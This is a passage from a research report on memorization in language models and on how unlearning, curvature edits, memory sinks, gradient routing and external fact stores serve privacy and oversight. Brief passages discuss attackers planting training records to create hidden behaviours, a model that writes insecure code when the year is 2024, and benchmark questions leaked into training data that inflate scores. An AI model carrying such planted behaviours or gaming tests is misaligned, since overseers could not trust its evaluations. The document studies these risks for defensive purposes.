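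*Curvature* here means how sharply a model's loss rises when someone changes its weights in a particular direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the right weights stops the model from reciting it. Averaged over a lot of text, the curvature in those directions is low. Suppose a change in one direction raises the loss by 5 on one passage in 10,000 and has no effect on the others. The average increase is 0.0005. If a change in another direction raises the loss by 0.01 on every passage, the average increase is twenty times as large. Directions where the average curvature is low are therefore good candidates for memorized content, while general skills should depend on directions where it is high.

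Goodfire's own summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the edit in four steps:

1. Run the model on a random sample of training text. For each weight matrix (a table of weights between two layers), record the values that go in and the gradients at its output.
2. Use these records to estimate the curvature in each direction.
3. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum of components, each with its own curvature.
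4. Set the components with low curvature to zero.

The estimate in the second step treats each component as a pair of directions, one for the input and one for the output. The component's curvature is λ × μ, where λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction and μ measures how strongly the text uses the input direction. For example, two output directions with λ of 4 and 1 and two input directions with μ of 3 and 1 make four components, with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, which in this example means keeping only the component with a curvature of 12. They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data.

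They compared the edit with two other methods. *Balanced Subnet* starts from a list of memorized passages and learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on those passages but still does well on others. A form of pruning, which needs no text at all, splits a weight matrix into components by size and discards the smallest. The researchers tested all three on passages from the model's training data and on historical quotations that none of the methods had used:

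| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Pruning by size | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. All three methods did some general damage, but the curvature edit and simple pruning, which don't target particular passages, were much better than Balanced Subnet at stopping the model from reciting quotations. Balanced Subnet had mostly learned to suppress the passages on its list. The curvature edit had little advantage over pruning in this model. The difference was larger in a smaller model, where 27.7% of quotations remained after the curvature edit and 39.6% after pruning.

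The method also relies on some labelled examples, because the researchers used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how strongly.

A related study, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), used curvature to detect when image generators begin to memorize. It measured how the loss responds to changes in an image, rather than in the weights. This could show that a model had started to memorize its data, but the signal was clearest when memorization was already high, so a developer could hardly rely on it to stop training in time. Curvature also did not reveal how many copies of a particular image were in the training set.

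### Lost sums and recovered labels

The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. Merullo and colleagues report these scores as a share of what the model achieved before the edit:

| Task | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
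| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned in the same words as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It then made an arithmetic error, adding them up to 220 instead of 260.

The researchers can't tell whether the model had memorized individual sums or whether precise calculation uses weights that few other tasks need. Average curvature would be low in either case. The edit therefore removes what is rarely used, including but not limited to memorized text. Factual recall showed the same pattern. Accuracy on countries' largest cities stayed about the same, but accuracy on companies' chief executives, which are among the rarer facts in the test, fell by 78%.

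In image classifiers, the edit removed unwanted memorization. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. After the edit, the network gave the memorized label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Pruning by size removed just as many memorized labels, but it recovered fewer correct ones (58.9%) and hardly improved accuracy on new images.

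These networks evidently still held enough general knowledge to classify most of the mislabelled images, but memorization had been overriding it. Similarly, the small addition network computed the right sum before replacing it with a memorized wrong one. However, the wrong labels were deliberately added noise, whereas much of what a language model memorizes is true and some of it is useful.

### Forgotten or hidden

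A model that stops reciting a passage may still contain it. Merullo and colleagues write that they "make no claims about fully removing memories from models". When they started their prompts at a different point in a memorized passage, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens instead of 6.6. With Balanced Subnet, the average rose from 4.6 to 9.8. Both methods did better than the older ones Huang and colleagues had tested this way, but the models still reproduced some of the lost text after the prompts changed.

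*Unlearning* means trying to make a model forget particular data. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well it works in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and applied four methods that change a model's weights to make it forget two of those authors. On the standard test, the model then behaved much like one that had never seen the two authors. But when the researchers questioned it more persistently, they could often still recover the facts, nearly as often as from a model that had not undergone unlearning.

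The result comes from one small model and two invented people. A program judged whether each answer revealed a fact, and human reviewers agreed with seven of the ten decisions they checked. Still, the gap between the standard test and the harder one is too large for a few misjudged answers to explain. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

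Other findings support the idea that the facts remain in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) examined the internal values of models after unlearning and concluded that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found something similar when learning new facts made a model forget old ones. Teaching the model a fact by repetition had raised the log-probability of a statement of that fact. When the model could no longer answer any question about the fact, the statement still kept about 69% of that increase on average.

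Hidden facts can also return without anyone trying to recover them. In some settings in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), further training on new facts first hid the old ones and then brought them back. A developer might therefore check that a model has forgotten someone's details, fine-tune it for an unrelated purpose and release it with the details accessible again.

*Activation steering* adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values as it runs, for example to push it away from reciting memorized text. It doesn't try to remove what the model has memorized. A company that keeps its weights private can apply steering to every query, but if the weights are public, anyone can run the model without it.

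Suppressing memorized facts may be enough for privacy, as long as the developer controls all access to the model and determined users can't get around the suppression. It does much less for oversight, because an auditor who wants to explain the weights still has to account for those facts, and also for the mechanism that suppresses them.

### When forgetting has a cost

The surest way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it. This is very expensive for a large model, and it can make other people's records easier to expose. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) removed the training images most exposed to membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Some of the remaining images, which had been fairly safe before, became exposed.

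This happens because a record's exposure depends on how much it differs from the others. When the most unusual records are removed, the next most unusual stand out more. A hospital that removed its most exposed patients from the training data could not assume that the remaining patients were as safe as before. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its limit applies to every record whatever else is in the dataset.

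Forgetting can also make a model less accurate, for a reason that better methods may not overcome. Feldman set it out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types and a great many rare ones. Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs of birds, and 2,000 of them are the only photograph of their species. If each of these species accounts for about 1 in 10,000 new photographs, then together they account for

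2,000 × 1/10,000 = 20%

A model that ignores examples that are the only one of their kind will get most of that 20% wrong. It can't memorize only the useful ones, because it can't distinguish a correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird from a mislabelled photograph of something else. To be as accurate as possible, it has to memorize both. The argument assumes that training on other species doesn't help the model recognize a rare one, so ignoring these examples reduces accuracy less when rare types resemble common ones.

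Feldman's argument is about labels. In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved the stronger result that a model may have to store nearly everything in a training example, including irrelevant details. In one of their tasks, each example is a long list of zeros and ones. Examples of the same type have the same values at certain positions, and the other values are random.

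Suppose the list has 1,000 entries and a learner has seen only one example of a type. It can't tell which positions define the type, so it has to keep nearly all 1,000 entries to recognize another example. A second example would let it discard the positions where the two lists disagree, which are about half of the irrelevant ones. But if many types have only one example, any sufficiently accurate algorithm must hold nearly all the information in a large part of its training data.

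The task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how much of ordinary language is like it. But the theorem does rule out a general method that prevents memorization without reducing accuracy. It is also consistent with the losses described elsewhere in this section, such as VaultGemma's poor trivia score and the facts about chief executives that the curvature edit removed. When a photograph has a wrong label, however, the model does better without the memorized label.

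The theorem sets a minimum on how much information an accurate system must hold, wherever the system stores it. A system could meet that minimum by keeping records in a separate list instead of in the network's weights.

### Whether the model becomes easier to read

Premise 4 is that restraining memorization serves oversight as well as privacy. To support it, a developer needs evidence that a model that memorizes less is also easier to explain. The most direct evidence, which is about private training and attribution maps (a group of explanations that includes saliency maps), mostly counts against this premise.

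Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, trained seven network designs with and without differential privacy on six image datasets and five time-series datasets, such as heart recordings. They then used nine attribution methods to map which parts of an input were important to a network's answer. Maps from the private networks were generally noisier and more scattered. They also tended to be less faithful to the network, since removing the parts a map marked as important changed the network's answer less than it should have.

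In one dataset of artificial images, certain shapes determine the class, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation should highlight. The private networks' maps matched those shapes less well and, on average, spread over parts of the image irrelevant to the task.

The damage was worst for methods that compute a map from gradients, which reflect how the network responds to tiny changes in the input. It was smaller for methods that cover up part of the input and observe the effect. So some of the damage may be to gradient-based methods rather than to the network's readability in general. Private training also made many of the networks much less accurate, especially on the larger datasets, and a network that has learned its task badly may have no clear reasons for a map to show.

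Manna and Sett largely avoided the problem of accuracy. They trained ordinary and private versions of three kinds of network to detect pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The private versions used values of ε from 0.4 to 10, and almost all of them were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. For X-rays on which the two versions agreed, Manna and Sett compared how the maps ranked the pixels that counted in favour of the diagnosis. The average score was never above 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

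This shows that a doctor can't use an explanation of the private network as an explanation of the ordinary one, but not that the private network's explanations are worse. There might be good reasons for a network that has memorized less to rely on different pixels. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights can also rely on different pixels, so the low scores may not be entirely due to privacy.

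The strength of the guarantee may matter too. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) gives an example in which several private networks mistook the same face for a happy one. At ε = 0.5, the important pixels were scattered at random, but with weaker privacy they began to form recognizable features. This is only an illustration, but we would expect it if heavy noise kept the network from learning those features properly.

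None of these studies measures opacity, because attribution maps don't explain how the parameters produce an answer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of features or circuits in language models with and without private training, or before and after an edit that removes memorized text. Merullo and colleagues report what the model can still do after their edit, not whether it is easier to explain.

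Removing memorization may or may not make a network easier to interpret. Memorized exceptions made a neuron in the small addition network harder to describe, so removing them might make it easier to describe. But private training adds noise to all the weights, and the toy networks that learned general features still stored them in superposition. OpenAI's sparse models became easier to interpret because training removed most of their connections, which neither differential privacy nor the curvature edit does.

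Researchers could run a proper test with existing tools. They could train two language models of the same size, one on text with many repeated passages and one on text without them, until both predict new text equally well. They could then compare the size of the circuits for the same tasks, as Gao and colleagues did, or the share of weights whose effects a short rule can predict. Equal performance is important because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

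An easier test would be to apply the curvature edit to the addition network. If the edit removed the exceptions from the neuron that responded to two ranges of sums but left the ranges intact, it would make at least one neuron easier to read. But the edit might destroy the ranges, since arithmetic was among the abilities that declined most when Merullo and colleagues edited a language model.

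## Moving memorized content into a separate store

An accurate model may have to store many details of individual training examples, but it can store them outside the weights it uses for grammar and reasoning. Several groups have built language models that put these details in a known place, where a developer can switch them off or delete them.

This work hopes to produce what is often called a "cognitive core", a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The software engineer Sean Goedecke says the idea is attractive because a tiny model might devote all its parameters to looking up facts stored elsewhere and reasoning about them. If people could also read, edit and delete those facts, the developer would have something like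 the phone list for private details and a smaller network to explain.

Some designs reserve a part of the network's own parameters as the store. Others use a database outside the network.

### Neurons reserved for memorization

The obvious way to reserve parameters is to label the passages that a model is likely to memorize and let training on them change only certain neurons. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried this with repeated stories. The model became worse at predicting new text because the rest of the network learned nothing from the stories. Removing the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them during training.

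In their alternative, every passage trains a set of shared neurons and some extra neurons called *sinks*. In one experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were shared and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each passage had an identifier that always switched on the same part of the pool and switched off the rest. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

This procedure has no explicit rule for putting memorized details in the sinks, but Ghosal and colleagues think they collect there because of interference. If a story comes up once every 40 updates, the 39 updates in between change the shared neurons in other ways and partly erase the story's details. The details survive in the story's sinks because those are switched off for most of these updates. Once the sinks predict the story well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from. General patterns still build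 up in the shared neurons because many different stories reinforce them.

The researchers tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using web text mixed with repeated children's stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. The models also predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. But part of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had apparently memorized something too. The method needs consistent identifiers. In smaller tests, it still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but not when 50% did.

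In *Memorization Sinks*, the developer removes everything in the pool together. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made it possible to remove one source at a time. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and a random-number generator, started from the article's title, picked 100 sinks for each article. On average, two articles have

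100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common in each layer. But 6 million articles have to use the same 8,000 sinks, so each sink serves about 75,000 of them.

To test removal, the researchers had the model fill in blanks about facts from particular articles. When they switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article, whereas two standard unlearning methods damaged recall of both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

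In another experiment, they treated the seven *Harry Potter* books as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model continued the opening words of the first novel with a report about a city council. An automated search for prompts that would recover the text worked no better than it did on a model that had never seen the books. Training on some of the text restored the rest no faster than the same training taught it to that other model, whereas it undid an ordinary unlearning method within 10 updates. These results are stronger evidence of removal than any of the edits to finished models could offer, but nobody has tried the method on a much larger model.

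The developer has to decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues say handling requests that don't match a predefined source is an open problem.

### Routing a whole subject

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a more general technique, in which labels on the data determine which parameters each example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to make biology removable from a model trained on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, and trained as follows:

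- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters.
- The network processes some of the other text with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole network normally.

Setting the reserved parameters to zero during training should prevent the dependence that caused Ghosal and colleagues' first attempt to fail. After training, the developer sets these parameters to zero permanently.

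At equal performance on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, and much of the biology the model learned from them evidently went into the reserved parameters. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after a common unlearning method. Reserving the parameters required about 5% more computation for the same general performance.

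Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge spills into the other parameters when labels are missing. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The spillover shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these are all very small models. The 0.7% figure is also an average over a whole language, so a single memorable address could still end up in the other parameters.

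*Gradient Routing* and its successors separate knowledge by subject rather than by person. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a core and several subject modules, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others. A hospital might find this useful for controlling access to medical knowledge, but it wouldn't help a patient who wants their own data removed from the model.

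### Lookup tables and topic memories

Other developers separate knowledge mainly to make models more efficient. An ordinary transformer can take several layers to identify what a familiar phrase refers to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In one model, the internal values at the last word first represented the country, then the royal title, and Diana herself only at the sixth layer.

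Their system, Engram, which they built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks such phrases up:

1. It takes the last two or three tokens of the text so far.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns them into row numbers in a large table.
3. Each row contains a list of numbers that the model learned in training.
4. A gate multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well it fits the context, and the model adds it to its internal values.

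Training fills the table without anyone labeling text as memorized. This works because each row changes only when one of its phrases occurs, so it is a good place to store what is specific to that phrase. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram did better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics than a model of the same size without it.

When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. This suggests that the table probably holds much of the factual knowledge. Switching off a part that the model had always trained with is disruptive, but general disruption should have hurt reading comprehension too.

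Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple organized the store by topic in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, then divided each group into 16 smaller ones, continuing until there were four levels. Groups at the first three levels got their own blocks of parameters. For each question, the model fetches the blocks for the question's topic. A model with 160 million parameters, for example, might add 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. Documents on other topics don't change those blocks, which protects rare facts much as sinks do. This kind of memory raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%.

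In a preliminary test of removal, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank reduced a smaller model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. Blocking parts of the bank is too coarse to delete one person's information. The third level has 16³ = 4,096 groups, so even the most specialized blocks serve about 780,000 documents each.

### Facts in a database

A database can hold individual facts as text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up instead of memorizing them. These models are now usually called limited-memory language models (LMLMs).

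Before training, another language model goes through the text and marks specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth. Each becomes a database entry with a person or thing, a relation and a value:

(Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769

The researchers insert a lookup into the training text before the fact. They then train the model on everything except the values that the lookups return. If M is the set of positions where those values occur, the loss is

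L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t that are not in M

The model is therefore rewarded for writing the right query and for using the answer afterwards, but not for predicting the returned date. When someone later uses the model, it writes a query, the database returns the closest match, and the model continues from there. Zhao and colleagues' database had 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia.

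Many facts don't fit this format. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, allow any short piece of text as a value and drop the written query. The model instead sends its internal values at that point, and the store returns the entry whose own list of numbers is most similar. Both studies compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size, and then tried them without the store:

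| Model and test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, supported claims in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| LMLM, completing factual statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Co-LMLM, questions on less popular subjects | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| Co-LMLM, supported claims in biographies | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The large drops show that the models rely on their stores, but the last column doesn't measure exactly what remains in the weights. A model can guess some answers from context, and Co-LMLM wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary model even without its store. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. Some of it probably got there because the marking model missed certain facts, so the network trained on them in the usual way.

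Deletion is simple. On a standard test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for some of them, and the model became statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned about those authors. This result alone is not very convincing, because other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten facts from models that did well on standard tests. But Zhao and colleagues also tracked the loss on the returned values during training. It fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when they excluded the values, as expected if the model wasn't memorizing them.

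*Retrieval-augmented generation* is simpler and can use an existing model. The system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The operator can edit or delete the documents, but even deleting the whole collection does not remove the facts that the model memorized in training.

### Has the opacity only moved?

These designs might only move the opacity. To test this, we can ask whether a person can read the store, whether any measurement shows that the rest of the network (the core) has become more readable, and whether anyone can explain what the model looks up and how it uses the result.

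| Design | Readable store? | More readable core? | Explained lookup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks | No, but each source has known neurons | Not measured | The choice of sinks, but not their use |
| Gradient routing | No, only the subject is known | Not measured | No |
| Engram | No, but each row has known phrases | Only indirect evidence | The choice of rows, and some of the gating |
| Topic memories | No, only the topics are known | Not measured | The choice of blocks, but not their use |
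| LMLM | Yes | Not measured | The query is readable, but not the reason for it |
| Co-LMLM | The values are, but not the keys | Not measured | No, but the result is readable |
| Document retrieval | Yes | No, it can be the same model | The passages are visible, but not their use |

Knowing where a model stores an article doesn't make the stored content readable. A developer can list the 100 sinks per layer that belong to an article, but each sink's weights also mix in content from tens of thousands of other articles. Engram's rows have a similar problem, since different phrases can share a row.

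A store that nobody can read can still be editable. *STEM* (2026) describes a model with a separate list of numbers for each token at each layer. When the researchers replaced the list for "Spain" with the one for "Germany", the model continued a prompt about Spain much as it would have continued one about Germany. The swap shows that the memory in such layers can be edited in some ways, although Feldman and colleagues write that it is not directly inspectable or editable. Someone who wanted to correct a single fact about Spain would still have to find out which numbers encode it.

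Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for interpretability in *MemoryLLM*. They train the MLPs directly on individual tokens, separately from attention, so that each token gets the same output in every context. The outputs can be listed in advance, one row per token. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as turning part of the transformer into a more explicit form of storage and lookup. The design removes context as a source of confusion for an interpreter, but the rows still contain numbers rather than statements. The design also reduces performance, which Jaiswal and colleagues try to recover with a compromise between it and an ordinary transformer.

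Engram provides the closest thing to a measurement of the core. Cheng and colleagues decoded a prediction from each layer and found that the early layers' predictions were closer to the model's final answer than in a model without the table. The values at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model. They conclude that the table does some of the early layers' work, leaving more layers for complex reasoning. That makes the core more capable, but could make it harder to explain rather than easier.

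A core without facts could still be hard to explain, as ARC's 432-parameter network was. Overseers also worry about behaviours, such as writing insecure code when the year is 2024, and a program that marks names and dates for a database would not move these behaviours out of the core.

Several of these studies also trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same text, so researchers could compare the two models' circuits on tasks that need no stored facts.

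An LMLM's written queries help oversight because an auditor can log them, see that the model looked up Napoleon's birth date, and check the entry it retrieved. This shows where the date came from, but not why the model looked it up or what it would have done with a different entry. Co-LMLM doesn't write out its queries, but it scored 46.5% on the questions about less popular subjects, against 26.6% for a model of the same size that does. An auditor can still read the entries Co-LMLM retrieves, which is useful because most of its errors on those questions came from retrieving the wrong entry and few came from misusing the right one.

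The model's decision whether to look something up is harder to check, because a skipped lookup leaves no entry in the log. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing a lookup before each answer improved scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model often failed to look things up when it should have. Engram's gate is similarly hard to check. It often opens at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great", but Cheng and colleagues chose the clearest of eight gate values for their illustrations and note that not all of the values have an interpretable pattern.

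The critic is therefore mostly right about stores made of parameters. A text database does let people read the part of the system that supplies facts, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the rest easier to explain.

### Stores that leak

Making a store readable also gives people something to steal. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, did the first study of this risk. They examined nearest-neighbour language models, which store many positions in a text together with the token that came next. When the model meets a similar context, it mixes the stored tokens into its own prediction:

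p(next token) = λ × p(from the store) + (1 − λ) × p(from the network)

Suppose λ is 0.25, and the network alone gives the next token of somebody's address a probability of 0.1%. If the store contains the address and gives that token a probability of 100%, the combined probability is about 25%. Huang and colleagues found that these models were more likely to leak private information from their stores than ordinary models were to leak it from their weights.

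Cleaning the store before use eliminated the risk when private details were easy to detect, as phone numbers usually are. Using separate networks to encode the stored text and the queries gave an even better balance between privacy and usefulness. Details that are harder to recognize were a bigger problem, so the researchers tried mixing public and private data for those.

The newer designs return text more directly. Co-LMLM copies the best-matching entry into its output, so one well-chosen question might be enough to extract a private fact. The experiments used Wikipedia and other public web text, so this did no harm, but a company that filled such a store with customer records would need strict control over who could query it. A store can also reveal whether someone is in it. Zhao and colleagues' database rejects matches that are not close enough, so a user who could see the rejection would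 learn that a person probably had no entry, as with the phone list.

Unlike ordinary weights, a database can check a user's permissions before it returns anything. A developer could give a doctor access to one patient's entries but not another's. The system must check permissions before it passes entries to the model, because a model that has received a private entry may repeat it.

### One address in three places

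Suppose one page of the training data gives the home address of a woman called Maria Lind, and she asks the developer to remove it. What the developer can do depends on where the address is:

| | Ordinary weights | Sinks | Text database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find it? | Nobody can point to it, but someone who knows the address can test for it | The developer can find the page's sinks but can't read the address in them | Anyone with access to the database can search for her name |
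| Who can delete it? | The developer, reliably only by retraining | The developer, if the page was a separate source in training | Whoever runs the database |
| Who can extract it? | Anyone with the right prompt, if the model has memorized it well enough | The same people while the page's sinks are on | Anyone whose query reaches the entry |

Deleting a page stored in sinks is harder than it looks. In the tests by Ghosal and colleagues, the developer stops using the page's sinks, but their weights stay in the model. If the developer has published the weights, someone who knows the page's title and the method for choosing sinks can switch them on again. The developer could permanently set those sinks to zero, but other pages use them too. If each page uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks in each layer, about 55 deletions would destroy half the sinks. Zeroing sinks might be acceptable for a few court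 orders, but not for thousands of requests a year.

If Lind's address was on many pages, the shared neurons may have learned it, in which case no choice of sinks would remove it. The database might also contain several copies, but the operator can search for them, delete each one and check that a new search finds nothing. The operator can't be as sure about the network, because if the program that prepared the training text failed to mark the address on even one page, the model may have memorized it in its ordinary weights, where it can't be found and deleted the same way.

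The developer can also release the network for others to study and keep the database private, so that a download doesn't include the addresses. But outside researchers would then be studying the model without the facts it normally uses, and they couldn't check which entries its answers relied on.

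## What overseers need and what privacy needs

Deleting Maria Lind's address from a database meets her request, and nobody has to understand the model to do it. But the deletion doesn't help an overseer find out why the model gave a particular answer, and it may remove an entry that the answer relied on.

A privacy regulator wants a limit on what anyone can learn about one person. Differential privacy provides that limit, and its proof covers every model the training procedure could have produced, so nobody has to inspect the weights. An overseer wants to know how one particular model will behave on untested inputs.

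### A private model and a readable one

Suppose a hospital trains a network on a million records to decide how soon emergency patients should see a doctor. The hospital uses differential privacy with an ε of 0.01, far stricter than VaultGemma's 2, and a negligible δ. In 5,000 of the records, staff rated women's chest pain as less urgent than the same pain in men, and the network learns to do the same.

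If training on all the records produces this tendency 99% of the time, the guarantee implies that leaving out any one record would still produce it at least 98.9% of the time, so no single patient's record is responsible. For all 5,000 records together, the limit is an ε of 50, which is effectively no limit, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. This isn't a flaw in the guarantee, because a network that couldn't learn from 5,000 similar records couldn't learn that chest pain is urgent either.

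Suppose another hospital uses a program with 40 rules that its doctors wrote. Anyone can read the rules, predict every decision and confirm that the program treats men and women alike. But if someone types in a patient's name, the program prints her whole file.

The second hospital's problem is much easier to fix, because an overseer who reads the program will see the command that prints files and can remove it. The privacy proof doesn't help anyone find the first network's tendency. An auditor could find it by submitting pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, but would have to think of that test first.

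A privacy guarantee does limit some bad behaviour. Suppose an attacker plants records in the training data to create a hidden behaviour that training would otherwise produce one time in a million. With an ε of 0.01, ten planted records could raise that chance by at most about 11%, to 1.1 in a million, while a thousand could raise it to at most about 2%. The guarantee therefore protects against behaviour that depends on a few records, but overseers still have to look for behaviour that the network learned from many.

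### Test questions in the training data

Memorization is a direct problem for oversight when a model has memorized the test. Overseers often judge a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways benchmark questions can get into training data. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. Some add the questions deliberately to raise a score. Removing exact copies from the training data does not remove paraphrases and translations.

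One way to measure the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new sets, much as Cooper and colleagues compared extraction from training passages with extraction from unseen ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8% higher on the old problems than on the new ones.

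A gap of that size can conceal a lot of memorization. Suppose a model can solve 70% of such problems and has memorized the answers to a quarter of the old ones. Its score on the old set would be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 77.5%

which is only 7.5 points too high, because the model could have solved most of the memorized problems anyway. If it could solve 95% of them, the same memorization would add just over one point. A small gap in a strong model is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't seen the questions. An overseer who only wants a rough idea of the model's ability need not mind, but one point may be the whole difference between two leading models.

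*EsoLang-Bench* also cites an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers reduced accuracy by up to 13%. Reordering would lower the score of a model that had memorized "C" as the answer to a question, but also that of a model with a general preference for C. Deng and colleagues instead hid one of the wrong options and asked models to guess it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some commercial models could. This is better evidence of memorization, because a model that knows the subject could work out the right answer but would be unlikely to guess the exact wording of a wrong one.

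The same work cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every kind of contamination, level of access and stage of training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found suspicious gains of different sizes in many models, so similar scores from two models may not be equally trustworthy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination also makes individual questions worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, which leaves most of the useful information in the hardest questions.

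A privacy regulator and an overseer may both want to reduce memorization but want the developer to remove different things. The regulator may be concerned about personal data such as home addresses, which don't affect a maths score, while the overseer may be concerned about memorized maths problems, which can inflate the score but don't harm anyone's privacy.

### What rare facts reveal about a hidden model

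Memorized facts can also help outsiders study a model whose developer keeps its size secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's number of parameters from the obscure facts it can recall. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Some ask when a little-known museum or journal was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them.

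After removing 89 questions, mostly because they had ambiguous names, Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rose steadily with size, roughly along the line

accuracy = 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

in percentage points. A model with 10 billion parameters should therefore score about 40%, and one with a trillion about 72%. Li then used the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores:

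| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

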